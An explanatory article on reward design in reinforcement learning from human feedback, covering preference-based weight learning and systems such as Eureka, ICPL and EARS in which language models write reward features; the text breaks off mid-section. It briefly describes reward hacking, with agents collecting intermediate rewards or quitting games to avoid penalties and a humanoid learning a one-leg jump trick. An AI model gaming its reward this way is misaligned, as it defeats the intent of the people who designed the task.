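# Language models that specify reward features for reinforcement learning from human feedback

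## Reward features, weights and learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent, such as a robot arm or the controller of a car, on people's judgements of how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a formula that scores behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly. In RLHF, the formula, or part of it, comes from people who compare two runs and pick the better one, steer the agent through the task, or correct it as it moves. In a growing number of methods, a language model lists the quantities that the formula measures, and the human judgements then determine how much each quantity counts.

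Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning in general, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers it in full. At each moment the agent is in some state (for a robot arm, the positions of its joints and of the objects around it) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. The reward function gives each step a number, these numbers add up to the trajectory's total reward, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total. Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which matters little for a task as short as carrying a cup across a room.

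This procedure does not check whether the formula captures what anyone wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score through behaviour that its designers did not want.

### Rewards as weighted sums

The traditional reward function in robot learning is a weighted sum. Each term starts from a reward feature, one measurable quantity that a short piece of code can compute from the state. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use four for a simulated car: how well it keeps to a lane, how close it stays to a target speed, how well its heading matches the road, and a penalty that grows as it nears another car. Adding up each feature over all the steps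 of a trajectory τ gives a list of totals, Φ(τ), with one entry per feature. The reward of the trajectory is then

R(τ) = w·Φ(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + …

where the weights w are the numbers that say how much each feature counts, and in which direction. Written like this, reward design splits into two jobs. Feature specification means deciding which features exist and how the code computes each one. The other job is finding the weights.

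A small case shows how the second job works. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a person who wants a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, so as not to spill on it. Suppose the reward has just two features, metres travelled and seconds spent near the laptop, and that both are costs: −p for each metre and −q for each second. Route A is 4 metres long and passes near the laptop for 3 seconds. Route B goes round, which takes 6 metres and 0 seconds near it. So

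R(A) = −4p − 3q and R(B) = −6p.

If q is zero, the robot takes A. The person would prefer B, but few people could say offhand what q should be.

Choosing reward weights is not easy for specialists either. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked people who use reinforcement learning in their work, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander until the reward matched an expert's idea of a good landing. One group saw only the total rewards that their weights gave to pairs of example landings. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and the resulting policies touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts.

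### Learning the weights from comparisons

It is much easier to show the person both routes and ask which is better. If the answer is B, then R(B) must be greater than R(A):

−6p > −4p − 3q, so 3q > 2p, so q > ⅔p.

The answer implies only that the penalty for one second near the laptop, q, is more than two thirds of the penalty for one metre of travel, p. It does not fix p or q separately, because doubling both leaves the ranking of every pair of routes unchanged. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) write every answer as an inequality of this kind, w·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0, and cap the overall size of w at 1 because only the ratios between weights affect the inequality. In the coffee case it is simpler to set p to 1, which leaves q above 0.67.

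The person is then asked to choose between B and a new route C, which is 5 metres long with 1 second near the laptop. If the person picks C, then −5 − q > −6, so q is less than 1, and the two answers together put q between 0.67 and 1. If the person picks B again, q must be above 1, so either answer narrows the range. A question comparing A with a route of 7 metres and 4 seconds near the laptop would give no information about q, because that route is worse than A on both counts whatever q is.

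The narrowed range also settles some choices in rooms the person has never judged. Given a clear route of 10 metres and one of 7 metres with 2 seconds near a laptop, the robot should take the second, because its cost is at most 9 and the clear route's is 10. The range doesn't settle the choice between a clear route of 8 metres and one of 5 metres with 4 seconds near a laptop, because the second route's cost could be anything from 7.7 to 9. The robot should therefore ask the person to compare those two routes next.

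Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, automated this choice of questions for a simulated car. Their system constructs the pair of trajectories for which the user's choice should rule out the largest share of the remaining weights. Questions chosen purely for information can be odd, though. Katz and colleagues give an example from a related method in which the user must choose between a car that repeatedly hits another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. They preferred pairs in which each trajectory was the best possible one under some plausible set of weights.

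People also slip, or change their minds, and a strict inequality has no room for that. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one trajectory rises smoothly with its lead in total reward:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B))).

With p at 1, B's lead over A is 3q − 2. If q were 0, the model would give the person a 12% chance of picking B. At q = ⅔ the routes tie and the chance is 50%; it is 73% at q = 1 and 98% at q = 2. Fitting the weights means making the answers that people actually gave as probable as possible, or, equivalently, minimising the cross-entropy loss

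L(w) = −Σ log P(preferred trajectory over rejected one),

summed over all the comparisons. The answer "B over A" contributes 2.13 to the loss at q = 0 and only 0.02 at q = 2, so by itself it pushes q upwards without end. The answer "C over B" pushes back. A contradictory answer raises the loss but no longer makes every choice of weights impossible. Here the overall size of the weights does mean something: larger weights widen every lead, and so describe a person who slips less often.

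The model is convenient but has drawbacks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use it to simulate human answers in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, but warn that it makes the learner assume one particular pattern of error. With a logarithmic loss, a single wrong answer about an easy pair can also add a very large penalty and shift the weights with it. Muslimani and colleagues propose a loss with an upper bound partly for this reason.

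Learning the reward is only half of RLHF. The full loop, as Kaufmann and colleagues give it, runs as follows:

1. The current policy produces trajectories, and people compare pairs of them.
2. The answers update the reward model, meaning the learned reward function.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score highly on the reward model.
4. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

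The repetition matters because a better policy behaves in ways that no earlier comparison covered. An untrained robot moves clumsily around the room, and comparisons of those movements may be of little use for choosing between two decent routes. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out a mismatch between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 fits the reward model to predict comparisons, but step 3 uses it to train a policy, and a model that predicts comparisons well enough can still produce a poor policy.

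Inverse reinforcement learning instead recovers the reward function from demonstrations, which are trajectories a person produces to show the wanted behaviour. The common "maximum entropy" version assumes that people choose trajectories with a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so they favour good ones but sometimes choose worse ones. It then compares the demonstration's feature totals with the robot's average totals under its present weights. Suppose the person guides the arm along route B, while the robot averages 4.5 metres and 2 seconds near the laptop. The demonstration has more metres and fewer seconds, so the update lowers the penalty per metre and raises the penalty per second near the laptop, and it repeats until the totals match. This method needs good demonstrations, which are hard to give with a many-jointed arm, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate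 the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparisons are easier to give, but each one carries at most one bit of information, as Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) note in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*.

### Two scores for a learned reward function

To test such methods, researchers often write a ground-truth reward, a hidden reward function that represents what the person wants. They use it to answer the comparisons in the person's place, and then to evaluate the learned reward function. Suppose that in the coffee case the ground-truth reward subtracts 1 per metre and 0.8 per second near the laptop, while the learned reward function wrongly subtracts only 0.6 per second near the laptop.

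| Route | Metres | Seconds near laptop | Ground-truth reward | Normalised reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −6.4 | 0 | −5.8 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6.0 | 0.67 | −6.0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −5.8 | 1 | −5.6 |

Normalised reward subtracts the worst trajectory's ground-truth reward from each trajectory's and divides by the gap between the best and worst, so the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. This makes tasks with different units comparable, but the scores depend heavily on the worst trajectory included. Adding a much worse route of 10 metres and 10 seconds near the laptop to the table raises route A's score from 0 to 0.95, even though route A has not changed.

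*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is based on rankings instead. For a set of trajectory pairs ranked by the person or the ground-truth reward, P is the number of pairs on which the reward function agrees with that ranking, and Q is the number on which it disagrees. Without ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), so agreement on 8 pairs out of 10 gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, complete reversal gives −1, and random ranking gives about 0. With ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties and Y counts those that only the person ties. A reward function that gets 8 pairs right and ties the other 2 scores 0.89.

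A reward function can do well on one score and badly on the other. In the table, the learned reward ranks the routes C, A, B, while the true order is C, B, A. It agrees on two pairs out of three, for a coefficient of 0.33, yet a policy that maximises it still takes route C and earns a normalised reward of 1. A reward function can also rank nearly every pair correctly but put the wrong option first, and training drives the policy towards that option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose the coefficient because training a policy in their simulators takes a lot of computation, and because they want to judge the whole ranking.

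Some evidence suggests that the coefficient is useful in practice. In the lunar lander study, a second group saw it after every change of weights, and their policies landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the first group. The groups had six and five members, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The second group still needed 44 changes on average.

### Why features came apart from weights

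A reward function can be a neural network that takes the raw state and learns what matters and how much at the same time, rather than a weighted sum of features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue for this approach because robots will encounter tasks for which nobody has programmed features. Their example is a factory arm that has never attached a chair leg, and they do not think its user should have to engineer a feature for the leg's angle.

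Biyik, Huynh and colleagues write in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that loosely structured reward functions need "tremendous amounts of data". Bobu and colleagues explain that this is because a flexible function can account for the same human input in many ways. If someone demonstrates carrying the cup around the laptop, they may want to avoid the laptop, but they may also always keep cups upright or just like curved paths, and one demonstration is not enough to distinguish these explanations. With the two coffee features, only one ratio was unknown, and two answers narrowed it to between 0.67 and 1. A network that takes in the 27 position coordinates of Bobu's robot arm and its surroundings has thousands of adjustable numbers, and the same two answers would leave almost all of them undetermined.

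A short feature list is very useful if someone can supply it. At first, engineers wrote the list by hand. Sadigh and colleagues learned driving preferences this way, and Katz and colleagues report that the participants in that work ended up with similar reward functions, which may mean that the features were too coarse to distinguish one driver from another. Designers also disagree about which features to include. Katz and colleagues use four for driving, while *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven, including distance from the edge of the road and a preference for the right-hand lane.

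Katz and colleagues measured how much their list of hand-written features left out. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, and a small neural network learned one extra feature from each driver's answers. The extra feature improved predictions on new pairs for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The hand-written features had already predicted the remaining driver's answers better than anyone else's.

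Bobu and colleagues had people teach the features. To teach "near the laptop", a person holds the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They call this movement a feature trace. They assume that the feature's value falls steadily along the trace and, unless the person indicates otherwise, that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. A neural network then learns a feature that ranks the states in this order, using the Bradley–Terry formula on single states. Every earlier state should score above every later one, so a trace of 31 states, about the average in their experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. Four traces were enough to learn simple features such as height above the table well.

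Once the features were in place, a few demonstrations were enough to learn the weights. In one experiment, the true reward combined one, two or three features. A network learning from raw positions received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, while the feature-based method received up to 10 traces per feature and no more than three demonstrations. The network eventually learned the single-feature reward, but the feature-based rewards were closer to the true reward on the other two tasks. This advantage was no longer reliable when novices taught all the features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, though the network still had expert demonstrations from the real arm.

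Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that learning weights for a short list of features took substantially fewer comparisons to reach a given Trajectory Alignment Coefficient than training a neural reward model on real trajectories. They tested this on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway traffic.

Teaching features by hand has limits that practice would not remove. Bobu and colleagues concede that a person may care about something as abstract as comfort without knowing what movement would demonstrate it. They also told participants which features to teach, so their study does not show whether people can identify the features a robot lacks. This matters because no choice of weights can add a missing feature. A language model can write the code for a feature from a description in words, and it can propose features that nobody has asked for. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from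 Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses both abilities, alternating between a language model that names missing features and inverse reinforcement learning that weights them.

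## Which part of the reward the language model decides

Language models are used at several points in reward design, and the literature does not always distinguish them. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) puts all methods that express rewards as code in one group. The group includes systems in which the model writes everything, including the weights, and also ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) writes the features and inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights. The grouping is reasonable because both kinds of system produce code, but they differ in who sets the weights. In the coffee case, the weights determine how many extra metres a dry laptop is worth, which the person decides in ELEMENTAL and the model decides in the other systems.

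A language model could do four jobs for the coffee robot. It could write the whole reward function, choosing both the features (metres and seconds near the laptop) and their penalties (say, 1 and 0.8). *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for this job. It could write only the features and leave the penalties to be learned from people's comparisons or demonstrations. It could label behaviour instead of writing code, for example by reading descriptions of routes A and B and answering that B is better. Or it could turn a person's words into a reward term, for example by adding a penalty to an existing reward function when someone says "not over my laptop, please".

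In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to label behaviour in games and negotiation rather than robotics. The user describes the wanted behaviour or picks a few examples of it. During training, a program turns each finished episode into text and asks GPT-3 whether the behaviour fits, and the yes or no becomes a reward of 1 or 0. In the negotiation task, an agent bargains over books, hats and balls. The user might give three examples, each with a short explanation, of a "stubborn" negotiator who keeps repeating one proposal. Averaged over four such styles, GPT-3's answers matched the hidden definition of the style 90% of the time, against 50% for a conventional classifier that learned from the same examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's answers showed the right style 80% of the time, against 33% for agents trained on the classifier's answers.

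Ten users then chose their own styles and supplied the examples. They rated how well the resulting agents fit those styles at 3.7 out of 5, against 1.6 for agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed. Agents trained to do the opposite are a weak baseline, so the pilot shows little beyond the fact that the labels steer training. Labelling also produces no explicit formula, so nobody can look up or change how much GPT-3 penalised a repeated proposal.

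In public health, *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) leaves a planner's existing objective unchanged, such as keeping patients engaged with a programme of outreach calls. The planner adds a wish in plain language, for instance that elderly patients should get slightly more priority, and the language model writes an extra reward for each type of patient. The planner doesn't specify how much "slightly" is, so the model picks an amount, then adjusts it after receiving a report of how the allocation changed.

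| Job of the language model | What it leaves to the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the whole reward function | A task description, and some way to tell good results from bad | *Eureka* |
| Writing only the features | Demonstrations or comparisons that set the weights | ELEMENTAL |
| Labelling which behaviour is better | A description or a few examples of the wanted behaviour | Kwon and colleagues |
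| Turning a person's words into reward terms | The words, and the reward function that the new terms join | Xiong and Tambe |

### Writing the whole reward function

In direct prompting, the simplest approach, someone asks the language model for a reward function, the model returns one with features and weights, and training starts with no learning from human judgements. The early systems all added something to this procedure.

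Language to Rewards (2023) let the language model choose reward features and set their target values, but engineers wrote the features. They supplied a template of sentences about the robot's motion and a library of small reward functions. One call to a language model filled in the template, and a second call translated the result into calls to the library. When Ma, Liang and colleagues rebuilt the system for comparison, its reward for a running humanoid consisted of three library calls, which set a torso height of 1.1, a torso speed of 3.6 and a heading straight at the target. The resulting policy did no better than one trained on the task score alone.

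Text2Reward dropped the library and has the model write reward code from the user's request and the simulator's source code. A person's continuing feedback guides the revisions (Cardenoso and Caarls, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, 2025).

Eureka also lets the model write whatever code it likes, but it replaces the person's comments with an automatic search:

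1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe. The prompt adds a short task description, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and some general coding tips.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each has to return the total reward and, separately, the value of every component. Some candidates crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
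3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each working candidate.
4. A fitness function, which the researchers supply, scores each policy. The candidate with the best score survives.
5. A program writes a report on the survivor, listing the value of each component and the fitness score at intervals throughout training.
6. GPT-4 receives the survivor's code and the report, and writes 16 new versions.

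Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the search has covered five rounds. The researchers ran the search five times for each task, producing up to 400 reward functions per task. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4 made the rotation reward steeper, changed the formula for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a third term meant to discourage fast spinning. It weighted the three terms at 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 without human input.

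The component report matters because GPT-4 cannot tell what went wrong from a fitness score of 0.1. If one component stayed flat through training, the learner could not improve on it as written, and the prompt advises GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the prompt advises shrinking it. Without the component values, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than one round of 32.

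Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including two-handed jobs such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Its rewards produced better policies than those written by the tasks' expert designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The result is more impressive because the reinforcement learning settings had been tuned for the human rewards. However, Eureka could test hundreds of reward functions against the same score used in the final comparison, and few human designers would test that many.

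In a smaller experiment, Ma, Liang and colleagues started Eureka's search from the human-written rewards, and Eureka improved on them whether they were good or poor. The researchers suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are worse at building a reward from them. If so, people may need more help combining the quantities than choosing them.

### What the fitness score settles in advance

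The fitness function is a short formula that the benchmark's designers had already written. For the humanoid, it is the distance gained at each step. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet, it is 1 if the door is open beyond a set point and 0 otherwise. Scores like this are good for ranking finished policies but bad for training, because an untrained arm almost never opens the door and so gets no hint of what to try next. Eureka turns an existing definition of success into a reward function that a policy can learn from.

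That work is useful, and tedious for people, but it comes after the hard part of the coffee case, which was deciding the penalty for passing the laptop. Tests of preference learning use a ground-truth reward only to answer comparisons, whereas Eureka uses its fitness function to rank every candidate directly and puts the function's values in the prompt.

Ma, Liang and colleagues replaced the automatic report with plain remarks that a person typed about how a humanoid was running, and used only one candidate per round. They then showed 20 people videos of this runner and of the best runner from the normal search. A large majority preferred the first runner, which was slower and steadier but scored lower on the fitness function.

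Cardenoso and Caarls also criticise Eureka for depending on a human-made definition of good performance. They have the language model write the performance measure as well, from a description of the robot and the task. Their method then chooses among the candidates by a vote of three separately written measures, without human involvement. On five tasks, its best of ten runs was comparable to Eureka's best or better, using a small, cheap model. The average run of either system did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks, so it makes sense to run either method several times. The tasks, such as keeping a pole upright, also left little room for a model to misinterpret the goal.

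### People in place of the score

The other way to drop the fitness function is to let people judge the results. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of Eureka's loop, but GPT-4 writes six working reward functions per round. A person watches a video of the policy trained with each one and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the code and component values of those two reward functions, a history of earlier winners, and an instruction to build on the better one. After five rounds, the person chooses an overall winner from the five round winners.

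Yu and colleagues count the human feedback as 49 judgements. Finding the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four more. Five rounds make 45, and the final choice adds 4. GPT-4 receives less information than this count suggests, because there are only 30 possible pairs of best and worst among six videos, which is under five bits per round.

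They first used the benchmark's task score in place of a person to pick the best and worst policies, and did not give the score to GPT-4. ICPL scored about the same as Eureka on nine tasks, including 12.0 against 10.9 for a running four-legged "ant" and 9.2 against 9.1 for the humanoid. Three older methods, which train a neural reward model from comparisons alone, did far worse even with 15,000 comparisons. On a task where a robot hand turns an object to one target angle after another, the best of them reached 0.3 successes in a row, compared with 13.2 for ICPL.

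Most of that gap comes from the language model rather than the human judgements, because the model can use the simulator's code and some information about what running or grasping involves. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the same number of reward functions without feedback and kept the best. This beat every older method given 15,000 comparisons on all seven of the harder tasks. Feedback adds a smaller amount, for example from 9.4 to 12.0 on the ant. None of the older methods had a list of features to work with, so the experiment does not compare ICPL with learning weights for known features.

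The scores are also the best from 150 trained policies, with six rewards in each of five rounds across five runs. Yu and colleagues disclose this and report that ICPL also scores better than the older methods on average.

When five volunteers did the picking on five of the tasks, scores were on average 18.4% better than with no feedback, compared with 27.4% for the simulated person. Much of the volunteers' average gain comes from the quadcopter, whose score improved by 55%, but that difference is tiny next to the variation between runs. The average gain over the other four tasks was about 9%, and the gain on the humanoid and one of the two robot hands was 1%.

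Judging policies from video is hard. In the first round, one volunteer chose among humanoid policies without seeing their scores, which ranged from 0.2 to 5.9. The volunteer picked the one with 4.5 over the one with 5.9 because the two robots ran in slightly different directions. The volunteer's later picks still improved, up to 7.0. Video also doesn't show mistakes in the code. The reward function behind that first pick subtracts a "force penalty" that is largest when the robot uses the least force, so it slightly rewards using more force.

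Human judgement is most useful when nobody can write down a score for the task. Yu and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to jump like a real person. The robot often learned a trick instead, lifting one leg and pushing off with the other, which passes any simple test of leaving the ground. An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), reports that in the first round the volunteer passed over this trick and picked a robot that tried to jump with both legs and failed to take off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred its jump to the best one that GPT-4 produced without feedback. All 20 saw the same two videos, so the vote is strong evidence about that jump but weaker evidence of how reliably the method would produce another. Each experiment took two to three days because the volunteer had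 to wait for six training runs between choices.

### One commentator and a judging model

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that Text2Reward and REvolve can consider only a limited number of candidates because a person has to watch each one. REvolve is a system for autonomous driving that also evolves its reward functions using human feedback. Their own system trains agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and one person comments on one agent per round.

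The task description is deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, first in English and then as code, with a weight for each component. A filter keeps the five that agree best with stored preferences, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and each is used to train an agent. A vision-language model then compares all ten pairs of these agents using video and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its answers into a ranking. One researcher watches the top agent and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt. A full run uses about four human comments and 40 comparisons by the vision-language model.

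The researchers added the filter because training takes a lot of time and hardware. A full run of Sophy, the superhuman Gran Turismo agent they used as a benchmark, takes about ten days on one high-end GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The filter probably did little in practice. When the researchers tested it separately, it needed around 100 stored preferences to predict reliably which agent would win a comparison, and no run collected more than 40. Those preferences also came from the vision-language model, not from people. In a separate test, that model agreed with people's choices 74% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79% of the time.

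Engineers and game designers had spent years refining Sophy's reward. The researchers ran each version of their system ten times and checked whether the final agent stayed within Sophy's limits for time spent in collisions and off the track, then whether it finished higher on average.

| Version | Human comments | Rewards trained per round | Within Sophy's limits | Finished higher than Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
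| Full system | Yes | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward at a time, as in Text2Reward | Yes | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A model's comments instead of a person's | No | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few comments from one person improved clean driving more than training five candidates instead of one. That person was one of the researchers, though, and someone who knows both racing and reward functions probably writes more useful comments than a typical player would.

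### Choosing among the model's proposals

In all of these systems, human feedback works on reward functions that the model has already proposed, so what it can achieve depends on how much the proposals differ. In Gran Turismo they differed little. All 200 reward functions that the researchers analysed had components for collisions, leaving the track and making progress, and 91% had one for smooth driving. When the researchers adjusted only the weights of the other rewards to match the best generated one, the average correlation was nearly 1, which means the proposals were mostly the same reward function with different weights.

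Adjusting the weights to match Sophy's reward closed less of the gap. One possible reason is that Sophy's reward estimates who caused a collision and penalises Sophy's car when it is at fault, whereas none of the ten most common kinds of generated component mentions fault.

Choosing a video cannot directly fill a gap like that. Suppose that none of six reward functions for the coffee robot mentions the laptop, and all six robots carry the cup straight over it. The person can pick the least bad route but cannot say what is wrong with it, so the model has to guess from the code of the best and the worst, though it might guess well. The earlier version of *ICPL* lists as a limitation its dependence on how varied the model's first reward functions are. A stronger model than GPT-4 would presumably propose better ones, but the person would still only be able to choose among them. A written comment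 such as "you're too close to the laptop" can add a quantity that may be missing from all the candidates.

These systems also have no calculation that fits the weights to what people said, like the one that narrowed the laptop penalty. In one ICPL run on the humanoid, with the simulated person, the weight on speed went from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and back to 0.7 over five rounds, and only the last round added a new component, for staying upright. GPT-4 made each change by judgement after learning which candidate had won. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues say they took no special care over the weights and suggest that better tuning could make good agents more consistent. In a small test, they adjusted the weights of two weak reward functions to match the best one and retrained. One improved, and the other finished races higher but collided more.

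## Features written by the model, weights learned from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restore that calculation in Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). A language model writes the reward features, with code for each, and a program then fits the weights to answers about which of two trajectories is better. "Experience-free" means that EARS never runs the robot or the simulator while it builds the reward function. The questions are about imaginary trajectories, so people avoid the wait for policies to train that ICPL required.

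The usual argument for dividing the work this way is that language models are good at naming relevant quantities but bad at choosing numbers. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) gives an example from Language to Rewards, where the model chose a torso height of 0.3 metres for a four-legged robot that was supposed to moonwalk. When asked why, it replied that the value was arbitrary and should depend on the robot.

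### From a task description to imaginary trajectories

One of the EARS test cases is a simulated epidemic. Lockdown regulations range from stage 0 to stage 4, and at each of 192 steps the agent can tighten them by one stage, loosen them by one or leave them unchanged. The agent observes 312 numbers. EARS receives a description of the task and of these numbers, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, plays both roles in a scripted conversation. The "stakeholder" stands in for someone with an interest in the outcome, and the "facilitator" helps turn that interest into code.

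1. The conversation produces a list of candidate objectives, such as keeping people out of intensive care.
2. It drops the objectives that the agent's observations cannot measure.
3. It turns each remaining objective into a Python function, which becomes a reward feature. The prompt asks for a "small set" but fixes no number.
4. The stakeholder gives the lowest and highest value that each feature can take at one step, and a separate call to the model converts these into a range for the whole run.

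Suppose the conversation yields three features: the percentage of the population that is critically ill, the severity of the regulations on a scale from 0 to 1, and the size of any change of stage. Over 192 steps, the severity total can range from 0 to 192, and the illness total from 0 to 19,200. Some features need different treatment because their range doesn't grow with the length of the run. A patient's death, for instance, happens at most once, so its total is always 0 or 1.

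The reward of a trajectory is w·Φ(τ), which depends only on the feature totals. A learner can therefore estimate w from judgements about which of two lists of totals is better, without a real epidemic. EARS generates each list by drawing every feature's total at random from that feature's range. The two lists in a pair may differ in at most two features, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect people to judge such pairs more reliably.

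Drawing each total separately takes little computation, but it can produce impossible runs. For example, one list might combine a severity total of 192, which requires the strictest stage at every step, with 50 changes of stage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about such runs.

Most random pairs are also useless as questions. Under one hidden reward in the epidemic experiments, having 1% of the population critically ill for one step is exactly as bad as spending one step at the strictest lockdown stage. Two random lists differ by about 6,400 on the illness total and about 64 on the severity total, so almost any labeller will choose the list with less illness. Only about one random pair in 150 has a severity gap larger than its illness gap, and only answers to those pairs could show that the labeller gives lockdowns more than a negligible weight.

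### Choosing the next question

EARS looks for pairs that plausible weights rank differently. It has one rule for a labeller who never makes mistakes and another for a labeller who sometimes does.

For the perfect labeller, it uses linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. An example is four imaginary epidemics that differ only in lockdowns and illness.

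| Run | Steps at the strictest stage | Average critically ill | Illness total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.25% | 48 |
| B | 84 | 0.5% | 96 |
| C | 48 | 0.5% | 96 |
| D | 96 | 0.5% | 96 |

Let p be the penalty for a strict step and q the penalty for one unit of illness, and suppose we know from earlier answers that both are positive. The labeller prefers A to B. A has 36 more strict steps and 48 fewer units of illness, so 48q > 36p, which means q > 0.75p.

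EARS next checks whether to ask the labeller about A and C. A's lead over C is 48q − 72p. With both penalties capped at 1, the weights that fit the answer so far give leads from −36 (p = 1, q = 0.75) to +48 (p = 0, q = 1). Some of these weights favour A and others C, so either answer will rule some of them out. A's lead over D is 48q − 24p, which can't be negative when q is above 0.75p, so the labeller's answer to that pair is already known. EARS counts a pair as informative only if the smallest and largest possible leads have opposite signs.

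After the last question, a linear program finds weights that are consistent with every answer. There are usually many such sets of weights, and EARS uses whichever one the program finds.

One wrong answer can make this set empty, so when the labeller makes mistakes, EARS switches to an ensemble of ten small neural networks. Each network learns from all the answers so far and predicts the chance that the labeller will prefer one run to the other. EARS then shows the labeller the pair for which the ten predictions vary most. EARS uses the networks only to choose pairs. At the end, it fits one weighted sum to all the answers with the cross-entropy loss, so the reward function is still a short formula that a person can read.

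*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns comparisons of language models' answers, starts from the intuition that the most informative pairs to ask about are those with nearly equal rewards. This is often true, but a pair can look like a tie for two reasons. If five of the ten networks give run A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other five give it 10%, the average is 50%, and the labeller's answer will show which five are closer to the truth. If all ten give it 50%, the average is the same, but the answer is a coin toss and can't show which networks are closer.

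*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a measure for robot arms that distinguishes these cases. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. This is 0.53 bits in the split case (1 bit of uncertainty about the answer minus 0.47 for the labeller's own mistakes) and 0 in the coin-toss case.

This measure works poorly when the robot's starting beliefs about the weights are misleading. Merker and colleagues begin with demonstrations, and a person showing a robot how to carry coffee may pay attention to the laptop but forget the bystander. The robot then starts with a misleading belief about the bystander and uses its early questions to correct it. A method described in the next section identifies the features that the person taught badly. Merker and colleagues make the robot's beliefs about those features flat,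 keep its beliefs about the well-taught ones, and pull the weights of irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, towards zero. The robot's questions then concentrate on the bystander.

The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. In simulation, the corrected starting beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and each worked better with the other. The explanations carry a risk because the fitting assumes that the person ignored every other feature. If the robot asks someone to focus on the bystander and they reject a route because it also goes over the laptop, the robot will learn something false about the bystander.

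### Learned weights against written ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulators, each with two hidden rewards:

- **Epidemic.** The basic reward penalises critical illness, strict regulations and changes of stage. The political reward adds a penalty for tightening the rules while infections are very low.
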